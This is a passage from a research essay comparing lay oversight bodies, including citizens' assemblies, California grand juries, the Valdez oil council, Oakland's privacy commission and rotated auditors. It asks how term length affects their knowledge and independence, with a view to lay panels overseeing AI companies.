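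There appears to be less evidence on how members learned and how many stayed in Paris than in Ostbelgien. Ville de Paris (2023) sent the first cohort a questionnaire about the working process, the content of the sessions and what members had learned. Such a survey can record whether members felt competent when they left, but it can't show what the next cohort lost through their departure.

Ostbelgien's example also influenced the German city of Aachen. *Permanent citizens' assembly in Aachen* describes a Citizens' Secretariat that provides continuity, looks after the quality and implementation of results, and monitors the independence of the procedure. The secretariat is itself part of the city administration, which the assembly advises. The description covers the secretariat's intended duties, not how well it performs them.

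Regular replacement gives small groups a turn, a benefit that these local accounts do not measure. In an example from Kalaycı and Micha, one group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. A panel of four can give two seats to the first group and one to the second, which leaves one seat for the two small groups. Over two panels, each small group can have a seat. Kalaycı and Micha also warn that a smaller panel drawn from a larger representative one may not represent the population. This matters for Ostbelgien because its council comes from former assembly members who are willing to continue.

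### The French climate convention

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had only one group of members. These 150 people, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their work "without filter", and he accepted all but three proposals. The 2021 climate law left out or weakened many of them.

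After they went home, the members formed an association, Les 150, to explain the proposals to the public and push for their adoption. The convention met again in February 2021 to judge the response, and members rated how far the government had taken up their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10. So departing members can keep using their knowledge in public life. These members knew exactly what the government had promised, because the proposals were in writing and the president had made the promise in public.

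But they had little power to enforce it. In Ostbelgien, the law gives the council a continuing role and requires politicians to return a year later, while the French members depended on publicity and their own free time. Public opinion may not have helped them much. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) found that the convention's members were broadly representative of the general population, though somewhat more favourable to climate policy at the start. A majority of the public supported every measure except one, but many people had not heard of the convention or did not trust it, and many believed it was unrepresentative.

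### Governments and companies

All these bodies advise elected governments, and only Ostbelgien's council has a continuing duty to check whether politicians keep their promises. Those politicians voted to create the council, and the region is so small that most of them hold another job and regularly meet residents. They must explain publicly why they reject a proposal. An AI company might have good commercial reasons to keep a failed test secret, and the Ostbelgien evidence doesn't show how newcomers would cope with an organisation that hides things from them.

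The Ostbelgien studies also can't isolate the effect of rotation. None of them compares a long-serving council with a short-serving one, and the scheme was new to everybody when the researchers saw members rely on the secretary. Some of that reliance may fade as the council develops its own habits. Velghe and colleagues report that the council is playing an increasingly active role, although they say turnover and the pandemic delayed its progress.

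The closest proposal for a company setting has not yet been put into practice. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes "consent assemblies" in which randomly chosen people would decide for a wider group whether a company may use the group's data, including to train generative AI. Members would get information from different stakeholders, not only from the company. A short-lived assembly could set conditions for consent, but it could not check later whether the company had met them.

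## How do lay watchdogs over industries and public agencies keep their knowledge?

Lay watchdogs over public agencies and industries routinely check whether organisations have kept their word. Three American examples do this with very different resources. California's civil grand juries investigate local government and replace most of their members every year. In Alaska, a citizens' council with paid staff has watched an oil terminal and its tankers since 1990. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews the surveillance technology that the city's police and other departments use. Independent evaluations of the three seem scarce, so most of the evidence comes from their own records, people who train their members, and local reporters.

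### A new grand jury every year

Civil grand juries investigate local government rather than try cases. Each usually has 19 members, who spend a year choosing what to investigate, interviewing officials and publishing recommendations. *A Practical Guide to Supervising Civil Grand Juries* (Jahr, 2020) explains the system to the judges who run it. About three-quarters of courts recruit volunteers. Judges or court staff interview the applicants, and the court then draws the jurors at random from a pool of usually 25 to 30. Chance therefore matters less than in a citizens' assembly, and Jahr concedes that most juries lack diversity in race, sex and age.

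By law, jurors can examine almost all public records in their county without a subpoena, including police officers' personnel files but not legally privileged advice. They may not investigate private businesses. Most juries can't afford to hire an expert, so they have to make sense of the records themselves.

An association made up largely of former jurors trains more than 90% of new jurors, in two-day seminars with over 300 pages of material. Each new jury therefore learns how to do the job from people who work for neither the county nor the court. Knowledge of particular cases is harder to pass on, because jurors must keep their evidence and discussions secret. A jury may give its investigation files to the next jury, and often does, especially when complaints arrive late in the term. Jahr advises courts and juries to shred those files at the end of the second year and destroy the minutes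 of full meetings at the end of the first.

Some jurors also stay for a second year. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 901*, a judge may keep up to ten willing members, but Jahr reports that most courts keep only three or four, about a fifth of the jury. These holdovers can show newcomers how the work is done, but they can also try to control the new jury or insist on returning to last year's pet issues. Jahr therefore recommends choosing them with advice from the outgoing foreperson and the jury's legal adviser.

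In most counties that adviser is the county counsel, whose office also represents bodies the jury investigates. When the two roles conflict, the office usually keeps the lawyers advising the jury separate from those representing the agency. Even so, a lawyer for the county can influence which jurors stay on with last year's knowledge. A holdover who seems a nuisance for not dropping an issue may be the only juror who remembers that an agency never answered the question.

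### Who reads the reply

Agencies must answer a jury's recommendations in writing, within 60 days for elected county officers and agency heads and 90 days for governing boards. An agency that disputes a finding must explain why, according to Placer County Superior Court's *California Penal Code Section 933.05*. Jahr says late or incomplete answers are fairly common.

A jury's term has often ended by the time an agency answers its recommendations. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 933* requires the foreperson to remain available for 45 days after the term to explain them. If a jury publishes on its last day, an agency can reply on time but two weeks or more after that period ends.

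The next jury inherits the agencies' answers and must keep them for at least five years, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. Checking them is harder. The jurors' association teaches new jurors to ask whether an agency did what it promised and, if it didn't, to consider a new investigation. But California Grand Jurors' Association (2020) reported that Mendocino County's jury had never before published a review of the answers to its predecessors' reports. Another jury complained that its county had never had a coordinated way to track recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Seeks System to Track Its Ideas*.

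The Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury publishes a review every year, and one jury looked back over four years of promises. One promise stemmed from the 2018–19 jury's examination of the county's behavioural health budget. That jury recommended that the Department of Health Services evaluate its contracts with community organisations faster and create measures of their performance. The department later said that it had adopted new budget policies in the summer of 2019. The jurors' term was ending by then, and if Sonoma followed Jahr's advice, it shredded their files a year later.

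More than four years after the original report, the reviewing jury found that contract performance had been poor since 2022 and that the department published no performance measures. It marked the recommendation as not implemented. The department had always known whether the measures existed. The jurors could find out because the recommendation was specific and the missing measures should have been public. They had no similar way to check a companion recommendation that the County Administrator's Office write procedure manuals for the department, and they marked it as implemented after that office confirmed that budget practices had improved.

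Sonoma's review covered only recommendations for which officials had promised further study or future action. These are its verdicts for the first three years.

| Year of original jury | Implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented | No longer applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

So by the jury's count, officials had kept 38 of 52 promises in full. Some of the verdicts are generous. The 2019–20 jury had asked the county to commit to reducing youth homelessness to "functional zero" within three years, and the reviewers counted this as implemented because a 2023 survey found that youth homelessness had fallen. They also passed a recommendation to publish more realistic estimates of how long an earthquake would interrupt the water supply, although the water agencies were still studying their options.

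The review also appears to contain a copying mistake. Two recommendations listed under a 2019–20 report on water are identical to two from the previous year, and the outcome recorded beside one of them concerns a different matter. A member of the original jury would probably have noticed. The older promises have the best record, which may be because officials needed time to keep them, because jurors find it harder to challenge an account of events from before they arrived, or both.

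San Francisco's Controller's Office, a permanent body, reports to the county's supervisors on whether agencies have implemented, abandoned or are still studying each jury recommendation. It posts the results online because the 2005–06 jury asked it to. Ten years later another one-year jury asked the office to follow only the three most recent terms, which limited how far back later juries could easily look. Under that limit, a Sonoma jury sitting in 2023–24 would have missed the behavioural health contracts, because it would have looked back only to 2020–21.

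### The citizens' council at Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and caused one of the worst oil spills in American history. Congress concluded that complacency in the industry and among its regulators was a root cause. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 therefore required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and nearby Cook Inlet, according to *About the Council* by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). PWSRCAC monitors tankers and the Valdez terminal, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends.

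The council has 20 directors. Towns, Alaska Native communities, fishing groups and others affected by the spill each appoint a representative rather than drawing one by lot, so the directors are laypeople in oil engineering but have a strong interest in its safety. Their terms end on fixed dates, but a director can serve several. PWSRCAC (2026) told the mayor of Whittier in a letter that the term of the city's representative, Mike Bender, would expire that May. Bender had held the seat since September 2015. One long-serving director doesn't establish the average tenure, but each member organisation can clearly keep an experienced representative if it wants to.

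Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which operates the pipeline and the terminal, funds the council that watches it. The company signed a contract with the council in February 1990. PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska* lists access to the company's facilities and guaranteed annual funding among the contract's terms, and quotes a clause that denies Alyeska "any degree of control" over the council. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline.

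The council's funding is less secure than its contract, because the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years. It began at $2 million a year and is now over $4 million, but consumer prices have more than doubled since 1990, so the council may have no more purchasing power than it started with. The negotiations also give the company a regular chance to show displeasure. The council describes itself as independent, but it isn't a neutral source on whether the company has done so. The money does pay for specialists, whom most grand juries can't afford.

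Those specialists worked on a dispute about the terminal's East Tank Farm, a group of oil storage tanks. Secondary containment liners are meant to hold oil that escapes from a tank, and if they have deteriorated, a leak could do more damage than the operator's plans assume. PWSRCAC's *Science Night 2024* lists a board meeting agenda that included a review of a pilot study on how to test whether the liners were sound. The directors were thus considering how to measure the liners' condition, instead of having to accept or reject the operator's assurance.

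The dispute also concerned the terminal's contingency plan, which sets out how the operator will prevent and respond to spills. PWSRCAC's *Anchorage meeting and events, January 23-24* describes a January 2025 meeting where staff briefed the board on the plan's renewal and on a request for an informal review, prompted by concerns about the tank farm analysis. An informal review reopens a decision but may not change it, so the episode is better evidence that the council could form its own objection than that it could win.

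Alyeska knew most about the tanks, and the council's staff knew most about the plan and the arguments over it. Directors learned about the dispute from their staff without having to remember to ask, because reviewing contingency plans is one of the council's permanent tasks. PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning* proposes it as a protected project, meaning work that doesn't have to compete with other ideas for a place in the council's plans. The project's budget for the 2026 financial year was $105,000, less than 3% of what Alyeska pays the council. The directors still decide which tasks are permanent, because the board approves the list of protected projects every year.

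Alyeska also reports on its operations at board meetings. In January 2025 it reported completing an action plan that followed an assessment of its safety culture. A new director would hear about that plan by attending the meeting, whereas a new Californian juror might have to find an old promise in a file.

The council's knowledge depends on staff, who can also leave. PWSRCAC (2025) advertised for a project manager with expertise in terminal systems and regulation to lead its work on the terminal and support one of its committees. A long vacancy in that post might harm the council more than losing a director. Whether such employees become insiders themselves is a separate question.

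### Oakland's licence-plate readers

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has experienced members but much less information of its own. According to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026), the city's surveillance ordinance requires an agency that wants a new surveillance technology to get the city council's approval for a use policy, after a recommendation from the commission. The agency must then report on the technology every year, and the commission can recommend that the council let the technology continue, stop it or change the policy.

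The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has struggled to keep its nine seats filled. Its *Meeting Agenda* (2022) for October lists nine members, its *Meeting Minutes* (2023) from a year later list eight, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November lists seven. By June 2026 only five remained, the minimum the commission needs to do business.

Three of those five, Gina Tomlinson, Henry Gage and Jessica Leavitt, had served since at least October 2022. By the illustrative six-month estimate used earlier, all three had finished learning the job years before. The commission was short of people but still had experienced members, so it is a useful test of whether such members can manage without insiders.

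The test came from automated licence-plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and store the plate, place and time. Oakland's police began using a system made by the company Flock Safety in July 2024, and it recorded about 639 million reads in 2025. The police also let other Californian agencies search the data, including the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information between law-enforcement bodies.

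Between October 2024 and November 2025 the centre made 374 searches, according to minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026). Oakland's police linked 226 of them to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The centre had let another organisation, the Western States Information Network, search on its behalf. After an internal audit, the police questioned some of the searches and decided that a portion had broken SB 34, the state law on sharing such data. They cut off the centre's access in November 2025.

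Five months later the police sent the commission their annual report for 2025, which appears in the June packet, Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The police wrote that they were not aware of any violations or potential violations of the camera-use policy. They didn't describe the centre's searches. On data breaches, they relied on a statement of compliance from Flock's own security portal.

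The police had checked a random sample of 496 searches and found that 98% gave a report or incident number and all of them named a type of crime. But the sample included only searches by the department's own staff, so it couldn't have caught misuse by an outside agency. The police instead relied on a form in which each outside agency promised to search only when it had a need and a right to know. They reasoned that any search by an agency that had signed it met the policy's requirements.

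The only clue was that the intelligence centre appeared on the report's list of agencies with access in 2024 but not on its list for 2025, even though it could search the data for most of that year. A commissioner would have had to compare about 50 names with about 70, in a different order, to notice. The commission had to judge whether the system protected civil liberties, so the misuse was directly relevant even if, as the police might reply, only the centre broke the rules and the police found the problem and ended it.

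On 4 June all five commissioners voted to send the report to the city council with a favourable recommendation. They found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the system safeguarded civil rights. According to the minutes in the next month's packet, Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), they asked about search procedures and a plan to share data for investigations of illegal dumping. They dealt with six annual reports that evening and approved four without discussion.

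Two weeks later San Francisco's police announced a similar problem. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) reported that Oakland's police had not replied when the local radio station asked about it. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* explains that analysts at the same Western States network made the improper searches in San Francisco. The two organisations were then the only substantive item on the Oakland commission's agenda for 2 July, probably because of the news from San Francisco. At that meeting Oakland's police described what they had found and done the previous year. The commissioners accepted the account and asked for more information in the next annual report.

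The police therefore held the knowledge from the first suspicious search to the end, and will also write the next report. The commissioners' years of service didn't help, because only the police and the vendor could see the searches. A five-member commission with a full agenda was also unlikely to spend an evening comparing lists. Following up on the request for more information now depends on whoever sits on the commission in 2027, and the commission's records have sometimes run late. In March 2026 it was still considering minutes from May 2025, according to Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC agenda packet* (2026).

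The commission has objected to some proposals. In April 2026 it told the police to remove a request for a new vendor from an annual report on a records-search system, because the commissioners were there to review the past year's use. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million plan to continue and expand the Flock system, partly because members doubted that the company could be trusted. That question called for judgment about a known proposal, which experienced members could supply. The city council approved the plan 7–1 in December. By late August 2026 the city still hadn't signed the contract, according to a reporter who couldn't find out why.

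Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission in 2022 and 2023, resigned during the argument over the cameras, as did another member, Sean Everhart. Local News Matters reports that both objected to a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at the commission and the city council. Hofer then sued the city over its handling of Flock data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025), and has since spoken publicly about the searches in San Francisco. After leaving, Hofer kept using what he had learned, as members of the French climate convention did, but the commission no longer had the benefit of his knowledge.

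Other Californian boards review the same cameras. *Flock cameras under scrutiny* (Mace, 2026) reports that Marin County's new oversight commission voted unanimously in November to recommend that the sheriff immediately stop using plate readers. The vote came soon after the county created the commission, which suggests that new overseers needn't defer to the agency they oversee, though these members had the advantage of starting after months of news about misuse elsewhere. In *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras* (Avila, 2026), the police describe a five-member board they created, which includes critics of police surveillance and reports to the department. The members' names are not public, so residents couldn't tell if the police replaced a troublesome one.

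### Comparing the three

| | Civil grand juries | Prince William Sound council | Oakland commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service | One year, with a second for a few | Renewable terms; one director has served since 2015 | Three of five members in June 2026 had served since at least 2022 |
| Help from staff | County lawyers advise; little money for experts | Its own paid specialists | City staff run meetings; agencies write the reports |
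| Source of money | County | Alyeska, by contract | City |
| Rights to information | Almost all public records in the county | Access to the company's facilities | Annual reports that agencies must provide |
| Who knew most in the case described | The health department | Alyeska, then the council's staff | The police |

We can't isolate the effect of any one factor in this table from three cases, because the bodies differ on all of them. The council's persistence might come from its specialists, its money, its long-serving directors or its members living beside the water that a spill would pollute. The organisations they oversee differ too. Alyeska's tanks stay in place for decades, while a city can add a new agency to a data-sharing system in an afternoon.

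Panels with short terms can still keep track of old promises, as a Sonoma grand jury did when it found an unmet one that was more than four years old. Long service doesn't prevent dependence on the agency, since three experienced commissioners in Oakland approved a report that left out the year's most serious problem. In both places, the outcome depended heavily on whether anyone outside the agency could see the relevant fact. A panel overseeing a private company would have a harder time than a grand jury, which works under a law that opens government records but not corporate ones.

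California's counties could provide a better test. All 58 work under the same Penal Code, but their judges keep different numbers of holdovers, and only some juries check old promises. A researcher could compare how many unkept promises juries caught in counties that keep many holdovers and in counties that keep few. The comparison would have to account for each county's size and wealth, and for judges who keep more holdovers because the previous jury was unusually good. Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet.

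## Does letting overseers stay longer make them less independent?

Long service did not make Oakland's commissioners vigilant. Advocates of rotation go further and argue that long service makes overseers friendlier to the people they check. If they are right, some loss of knowledge from rotation may be worth accepting.

### Why short-serving juries are hard to cultivate

Bagg describes several ways powerful interests win over officials. They can influence who gets the job by pressuring the people who make appointments or by spending money on elections. They can appeal to officials' career ambitions, for instance with the prospect of a well-paid industry job. In what Bagg calls cultural capture, officials may also absorb the outlook of the people they mix with, without anyone trying to persuade them.

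Citizens drawn by lot for a few weeks would largely escape these pressures. Nobody picks them, they have no career in the field to protect, and they haven't spent years among political elites. Bagg would make service compulsory so that people with a special interest don't fill the places, and would protect jurors as courts already do, with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial.

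Short terms provide only part of this protection. A lottery stops a company from choosing its overseers no matter how long they serve. Short terms help prevent career ambitions and shared outlooks, which take time to develop. A juror who serves for two weeks has little chance to form them. Bagg expects that lawmakers chosen by lot, who would have to serve for years, would form factions, build political careers and acquire the biases of the people around them.

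There is some historical support for this. Bagg cites research by Oliver Dowlen, who concluded that ancient Athens and the late medieval Italian republics drew lots mainly to keep any faction from taking over public offices, not to obtain a representative sample. Athenians chosen by lot also audited certain officials when they left office. But these cases can't show how much difference short service made, and Bagg presents oversight juries as an unproven remedy worth trying.

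### A bribery experiment with changing partners

The effect of rotation on corruption is hard to study in real offices because nobody can measure bribery reliably, and because governments tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are being more careful anyway. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) therefore tested the effect in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, after the German federal government had ordered regular rotation of staff in sensitive posts.

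Participants, most of them students, played the roles of firms and officials for 30 rounds. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, the official received triple the amount, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of losing everything they had earned. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other people in the session three talers.

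Suppose a firm bribes an official with six talers and the official decides in its favour. The firm and the official each end the round with 48 talers, after the firm has paid the bribe and a two-taler fee. Each has 12 more than after an honest round, while everyone else has lost 48 in total. But the official decides after receiving the bribe, and would end with 54 talers by keeping it and deciding honestly. The firm therefore has to trust the official, who has a financial reason to favour it only if the same firm may pay again.

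Abbink and two colleagues had already run the game with each firm facing the same official throughout. In the new sessions, Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round.

| | Same pairs throughout | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Share of rounds with a manipulated decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

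With rotation, bribes fell by 44% and manipulated decisions by 67%. Rotated officials who had received an offer were also less likely to return the favour than officials in fixed pairs. Even with rotation, firms still offered bribes in about a third of rounds.

Results from later experiments are more consistent for officials than for firms. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players acting as officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers. German players acting as firms also offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes.

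Abbink's result is based on 54 people in the new sessions and 36 in the earlier ones. The game also leaves out the main drawback of rotation, because a newcomer could choose between the two decisions as competently as a veteran. Abbink says the gains would have to be weighed against the cost of training officials and the effects of their unfamiliarity with the work.

The speed of rotation matters too. Abbink's officials changed partners after every decision, but a panel that met monthly for a year would deal with the same company a dozen times before its members left. During that year, the members and the company would be more like Abbink's fixed pairs. A jury that decides one case and disbands is much closer to the rotating officials.

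### Rotating a person or a whole firm

Company auditors provide far more real-world evidence. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of shareholders and lenders, but the company pays for the work and can usually choose someone else next time. A senior accountant called a partner leads each audit. Changing only the partner is like replacing a panel's members while keeping its secretariat and records, because the audit firm keeps its files, its methods and most of its team. Changing the firm replaces all of these at once, as if the panel lost its members, secretariat and records together.

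After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American lead and reviewing audit partners to step down after five consecutive years, but it set no limit for audit firms. In 2011, the American audit regulator asked for views on making firm rotation mandatory. Businesses objected so strongly that the House of Representatives passed a bill forbidding the regulator to require it, according to CPA Practice Advisor, and the regulator later dropped the idea. The European Union, by contrast, limits both partners and firms, under a regulation reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*.

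| | Lead partner | Audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five years | No limit |
| European Union | Seven years, then three years away | Ten years, then four years away; countries may allow 20 years after a public tender, or 24 if firms audit jointly |
| Italy, 2006–2012 | Six years | Nine years |

Without a term limit, an audit firm can keep the same client for decades. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that the average Fortune 1000 company had kept the same audit firm for 22 years. About one in ten had kept theirs for more than 50 years.

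### Mistakes in the first years

GAO surveyed large audit firms and Fortune 1000 companies about limiting how long a firm could audit the same company. About 79% of both groups thought changing firms raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years, while the new auditor was learning how the company worked. Respondents' estimates implied that a change would add audit-related costs of 43% to 128% of the usual annual fee. But large companies' audit fees averaged about 0.04% of their operating expenses, so even the higher estimate would add only about 0.05% of operating expenses.

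The respondents had an interest in the answer, since firms could lose clients and companies could pay more. Almost none of the companies had a rotation policy. People who had lived with the rule were more positive. Researchers at Bocconi University found that 69% of Italian managers approved of mandatory rotation and 14% disapproved. Most interviewees there thought that the cost of switching auditors had stayed the same or fallen.

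Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, though the rule took effect only in the mid-1980s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming firms charged 16% less than normal in their first year while working 17% more hours, but later raised their fees by more than the discount. Outgoing firms didn't reduce their effort in their final year, though they charged 7% more.

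Researchers can't directly see how good an audit was, so they often look at accruals, the parts of a company's profit that depend on estimates and timing instead of cash received or paid. Unusually large accruals may mean that managers stretched the figures and the auditor let them. In Italy, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a company changed auditors than later in the auditor's service. The new auditors worked longer hours in the first year and still did worse, so the problem was probably not a lack of effort.

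Disciplinary records support the same conclusion. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) cites figures showing that 58% of the suspensions Italy's stock-market regulator imposed on audit partners between 1992 and 2004 concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Those years make up only a third of the nine-year maximum. The comparison is rough, because newly listed companies and clients who changed auditors early would increase the share of audits done in the first three years.

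Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta review American studies which found that accounting fraud was more likely when the audit firm had served three years or less. When a company went bankrupt, firms with short service were also less likely to have warned that it might fail. But American companies choose when to change firms, and a company in trouble may switch to find a more lenient auditor. Italy's fixed limit on service reduces this problem, since many firms left only because they had reached it.

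### What happens when nobody can reappoint the overseer

Under the Italian rule of that period, a company appointed its auditor for a three-year term and could renew the appointment twice. In the third term, the auditor's appointment could not be renewed again. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared the three terms for listed non-financial companies between 1985 and 2004.

Auditors were stricter in their final three years. Companies' unusual accruals suggested more cautious accounts, and losses were reported sooner. Share prices also responded more closely to reported profits, a sign that investors trusted the figures more. If familiarity had steadily weakened auditors' independence, those years should have been their least strict.

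The auditors who had served longest were the strictest, which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta attribute to the loss of any prospect of renewal. These auditors had also learned more about the client, and nobody can fully separate the two explanations, because every auditor in year eight had both more experience and no chance of staying. Either explanation is a reason to prefer one long term to several short ones that the overseen organisation can renew. The finding also weakens the case for short terms as a way to protect independence.

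People don't always try harder when they can't be reappointed. The study of bills and votes in states with term limits found that legislators who could not run again did less work. An auditor in the last year with a client still has to protect a professional reputation, keep other clients and avoid lawsuits, and knows that another firm will soon examine the same accounts. A panel member returning to ordinary life has fewer of these reasons to be careful.

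### Partners, firms and a fresh look

Rotation may still help if a new person notices what a predecessor had stopped seeing. Italy has required the rotation of both audit partners and audit firms since 2006. In *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) used data from 2006 to 2012 to estimate the effect of each. They found that signs of manipulated earnings fell by 26% to 36% when a new partner arrived. Changing the firm brought no further improvement, and investors seemed to trust reported profits less afterwards.

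One explanation is that losing the old firm's knowledge cancels out the benefit of a new partner. Horton and colleagues suggest another, that partners take more care because they know a different firm will eventually review their work and could embarrass them. Firm rotation would then be helping even though the estimate didn't show a benefit. The researchers couldn't choose between these explanations because Italy never rotated partners without also rotating firms.

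The United States rotates audit partners but not audit firms, and this seems not to improve audits. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the regulator's data for 2008 to 2014, covering about 3,300 companies and 2,385 forced changes of partner. They found no evidence that audit quality fell during a partner's service and little sign that the new partner's fresh look improved it. This could support the idea that partners need the threat of an outside firm, or it could mean that five years is too short for independence to erode much.

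Gipper and colleagues found evidence that American firms also tried to soften the change through "shadowing," which spreads the handover to a new lead partner over time. The transition was more disruptive when several members of the team started with a client together. Their earlier working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that switching firms disrupted audits more than a scheduled change of partner did.

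Other studies support changing firms. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang found that long service by an audit firm harmed quality, and that the American partner rule had not removed the effect, according to Accounting Today's *Study supports shorter auditor tenure*. In Europe, Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that new firms took a fresh look at the key areas of an audit, while a new partner's influence might be limited. Federsel suggests that a partner who joins an existing team inherits the firm's standard methods. A new panel member who relies on an established secretariat could do the same. This result doesn't contradict the evidence of worse early audits, because a firm can look at different issues without finding more errors.

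Spain never forced an audit firm to rotate, as Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues (2007) showed in *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, though it is often cited in this debate as a country that tried rotation and found that it didn't work. A 1988 law set a nine-year limit, so the first forced changes would have come in 1997, but Spain repealed the rule in 1995. The head of the American accountants' professional body told Congress in 2002 that Spain had dropped rotation after finding that it failed to achieve its goals. GAO's 2003 report described the Spanish rule without mentioning that it had never forced a change.

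Spain has since had to apply the EU's limit. According to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, many more companies changed firms after the reform. Incoming firms also offered significant discounts, as they had in Italy, though discounts don't show whether the audits were better.

### Company directors

Outside directors, like panel members, work part-time and depend on executives for much of their information. Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as something that may impair a director's independence.

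Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary found in their 2018 study *Zombie Board* that as a board's average length of service rose, the company's value and accounting performance first improved and then declined. They attribute the improvement to learning on the job and the decline to entrenchment, meaning that directors become too settled and too close to management.

Successful companies might keep their directors longer, so Huang and Hilary looked at outside directors who died suddenly, because nobody chose when they left. Share prices tended to rise when a death brought the board's average length of service closer to the apparent best, and to fall when it moved the average further away.

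This is good evidence that directors can have too much experience as well as too little. But a company's value also reflects directors' advice on strategy, their contacts and their choice of chief executive. The length of service that suits those tasks may not suit the narrower job of checking whether executives keep their promises.

### Is there a best length of term?

The evidence on directors suggests a curve that rises and then falls. A simple calculation shows what would determine its peak. As before, let T be the length of a term and L the learning period, but now measured in years. Suppose members contribute nothing while learning and then work at full competence, but lose independence at a steady rate from their first day, so that after D years they have none left. The average value of their service is

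((T − L) / T) × (1 − (T + L) / (2D)).

The first bracket is the share of the term left after learning, and the second is members' average independence during that remaining time. The product is highest when T = √(2LD − L²), which gives the following term lengths.

| Learning period | Independence gone after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
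| 6 months | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 3 years | 4.6 years | 7.1 years | 10.5 years |

With a six-month learning period and ten years until independence is gone, a three-year term scores 69% and a six-year term 62%. A one-year term scores 46%, slightly worse than a nine-year term at 50%. Scores change fairly little near the best length, so a designer doesn't need to find it exactly.

The calculation assumes that independence declines steadily, which the Italian evidence contradicts. If members become more lenient because they hope for reappointment, a rule against renewal would protect independence better than a shorter term. If personal ties are the cause, the speed of the decline depends on how often members meet the company's staff. Nobody has measured D for a lay panel, and the result depends heavily on it.

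Auditor research offers few estimates of the best length of service. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a Taiwanese study in which unusual accruals shrank as auditors gained experience with a client, then grew again after about five years. This is the closest the research comes to measuring a best length, but other Taiwanese research found that reporting quality kept improving the longer a partner served. An American study found that accounts became more cautious between short and medium service and did not deteriorate over long service.

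The legal limits don't settle the question either. Horton and colleagues note that the European Commission first proposed a six-year limit for audit firms, which was later weakened to ten years with extensions. The final limit reflects a political compromise more than a finding about when auditors lose their independence.

It is also doubtful that a lay panel should copy the five-year figure. Auditors have professional training and still seem to need up to three years to learn a new client. Laypeople doing similarly difficult work would probably take longer, which would justify a longer term, but a jury answering one narrow question might need only days. The best term for a panel therefore depends first on how much its members have to learn.

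## How far do these findings apply to a panel overseeing an AI company?

State legislators are the best-documented overseers who must leave on schedule, but their position differs from that of lay AI panel members in several ways. The table assumes that panel members are drawn by lot for one or two years, as in most proposals.

| | Legislators with term limits | Lay AI panel | Does the difference favour insiders? |
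|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service | Six to twelve years | One or two years | Yes |
| Selection | Election | Lottery among people willing to serve | Both ways: members know less, but a company can't help to choose them |
| Career ambition | Many want another office | No election to win, though an industry job is possible | Mostly no |
| Pay | A salary, large in some states | Probably a daily allowance | Yes |
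| Formal powers | Budgets, laws, audits and inquiries | Mostly advice | Yes |
| Task | Everything a state government does | One industry, or one company | No, if the questions are narrow |

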